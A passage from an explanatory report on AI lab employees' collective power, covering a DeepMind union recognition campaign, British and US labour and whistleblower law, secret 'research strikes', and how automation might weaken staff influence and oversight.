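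*Ballot on union recognition* says that a union that loses can't apply again for three years, which would take the campaign to around the start of 2030. Some people at AI companies expect full automation before then. Even on slower forecasts, staff could have less power by the time they could apply again.

### What recognition would and wouldn't give them

The law gives a recognised union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers the company serves. DeepMind relies on this limit in its dispute with the organisers, and the official guidance supports its position. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate over the military contracts that started the campaign.

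An employer can agree to discuss other subjects too. At Rockstar, union recognition would also have given staff the right to be consulted about AI and layoffs. DeepMind might give staff the right to refuse certain projects if they gave up something in return, such as part of a pay rise. Persuading Google to abandon a large government contract would be much harder, because the company would lose revenue and possibly future government work.

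Since 30 October 2026, British law has also given unions a right of access to workplaces to meet and recruit staff, though not to organise strikes. Employers that keep refusing access face fines of up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, speak to its more than 7,000 UK staff in person and online. Google said it did so to comply with the new law (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

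Access helps a union reach people who have never considered joining, but it doesn't oblige the company to negotiate. Prospect, which isn't part of the DeepMind application, wants enough members to seek recognition of its own and a say in how Google introduces AI.

### Research strikes

DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work that might significantly improve products such as Gemini but continue minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice. Participants would still be paid and would run less risk than in an open strike. But a company can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about, so a completely secret strike could slow research without winning any concession.

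A secret slowdown is also legally risky. Unions in Britain have to hold a ballot and give the employer ten days' notice of industrial action. Media News' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* reports that the government cut the notice period from 14 days in February. Staff who slow down in secret can't give this notice, so they could face discipline or dismissal. The law also protects strikes only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or duties. A strike for the right to refuse certain work would meet that test better than a strike against a military contract.

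An open strike in London might slow Google down less than the organisers hope, because DeepMind has researchers in other countries and agents could continue some experiments. Managers with good records of what people and agents normally produce might detect a secret slowdown more easily. Liguori told Steinhorn that she wasn't suggesting a strike was close, but she told other journalists that staff should have gone on strike in 2026 instead of relying on petitions.

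### Do safety staff have any power to lose?

Safety researchers may never have had much collective power. Losing the researchers who improve a model may delay a company's next product, while losing those who look for dangers might speed it up. Safety researchers' departure mainly hurts a company that needs their approval, depends on their technical work or worries about its reputation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the month after it dismissed the three safety researchers, but three departures so close to a release are a weak test of safety researchers' collective power.

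Safety staff can also gain power from their colleagues. Many people who build AI care about its risks, and some might leave a company that closed its safety team. If so, management would keep the team partly to retain people it can't easily replace. Safety staff would lose this protection if AI replaced those colleagues, even if safety research still needed humans.

Some safety work is directly useful to the company. Business customers want models that follow instructions reliably, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits or new laws. Safety staff have real collective power when they prevent such accidents, but much less when they study dangers that are unlikely to harm the company within a few years.

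### Would the last people matter more?

If a lab kept only 20 people to approve training runs and answer for the results, each of them might have more power than a typical researcher has today. One person could hold up the whole lab by refusing, and 20 people can agree on a plan much more easily than 1,000.

The remaining staff's power would depend on how easily the company could replace them. If it had just dismissed hundreds of researchers with similar experience, it could probably find 20 who were willing to approve the work. It could also choose people for their loyalty and pay them so well that few would risk losing their jobs. The remaining staff would be powerful only if they had rare knowledge or if the law gave them authority that the company couldn't transfer to others.

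A smaller staff also makes it less likely that anyone will report wrongdoing. Suppose that each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 99%. If only 20 know, it is about 10%. Even if each of the 20 were ten times as likely to report it, the chance would be only 64%. In reality, people influence one another, and the number who know matters less if everyone is afraid to speak.

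### Refusing, reporting and explaining

If AI companies no longer need their staff, society loses some protection against what those companies might do. Today, an executive who wants to train a model for a harmful purpose needs many people to cooperate. Some may refuse, and replacing them takes time. Companies also train their models to refuse certain requests, but a model can't leave for a competitor as an employee can, and the company that controls it can retrain it.

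Staff can report what outsiders can't see. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that AI companies do much of their own safety testing and hold most of the information about how their systems behave. Liguori's resignation drew attention to a clause in some of DeepMind's British contracts that banned staff from ever criticising the company. The Washington Post then investigated the clause.

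Google said it didn't enforce the ban against former staff and had removed it from new contracts. Current employees wanted it removed from existing contracts too, and according to Steinhorn, the company was considering this by 1 December. Publicity led to a concession on the clause within weeks, while the union was still waiting for a ballot after six months. But Google would give up far less by changing the clause than by leaving a military contract.

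Staff can also explain events to an investigator, such as why the lab ignored a warning or which result worried people. AI agents' records may contain the same information, but the company decides who may see them, and the important passage could be hard to find in millions of pages without help from someone who was there.

Employees are not neutral judges of their employers. Spider's Web notes that they can misjudge a risk, lack the full context or disagree with a lawful business decision. They may also share their employer's interests, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Public oversight therefore can't depend on staff alone, but it becomes harder when there are no employees to ask.

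### Which legal protections would survive automation?

Most employment rights don't depend on how hard a worker is to replace. In Britain, a union can seek recognition if the employer and its associated companies have at least 21 workers. An employer planning to make 20 or more people at one workplace redundant within 90 days must first consult a recognised union, which can delay the job cuts without preventing them. These rights would last until a company had almost no staff left, but a union has little to bargain with if the company doesn't need its members.

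Whistleblower protection also works only while there are people to use it. British law voids any contract term, even a lifelong ban on criticism, that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety to the right authority. The law doesn't cover every moral objection, so an employee who publicly condemns a lawful military contract may have no protection. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects staff who work on the most serious AI safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

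In the US, federal law protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. According to HR News, political campaigning can also be protected if it relates to people's interests as employees. Employees protesting a military contract may find that connection hard to prove. The law also excludes managers who set company policy. If automation leaves a lab with only a few people who choose its research and approve its largest training runs, those people might count as managers and lose the protection.

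Staff could try to use their present power to obtain promises that will outlast it. DeepMind's founders tried this when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, because Google agreed to keep their technology out of military use and create an independent ethics board for any human-level AI. The board met once. When the founders tried to separate from Google in 2017, Google raised their pay and they stayed. Google's AI is now available for classified military work.

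A promise that staff win from their employer lasts only if someone can enforce it after the staff have lost their power. In Britain, agreements between unions and employers aren't legally binding unless they state in writing that they are, but terms written into each employee's contract are. A contractual right to refuse military projects could protect a DeepMind researcher from punishment for using it, but not from redundancy once AI could do the work.
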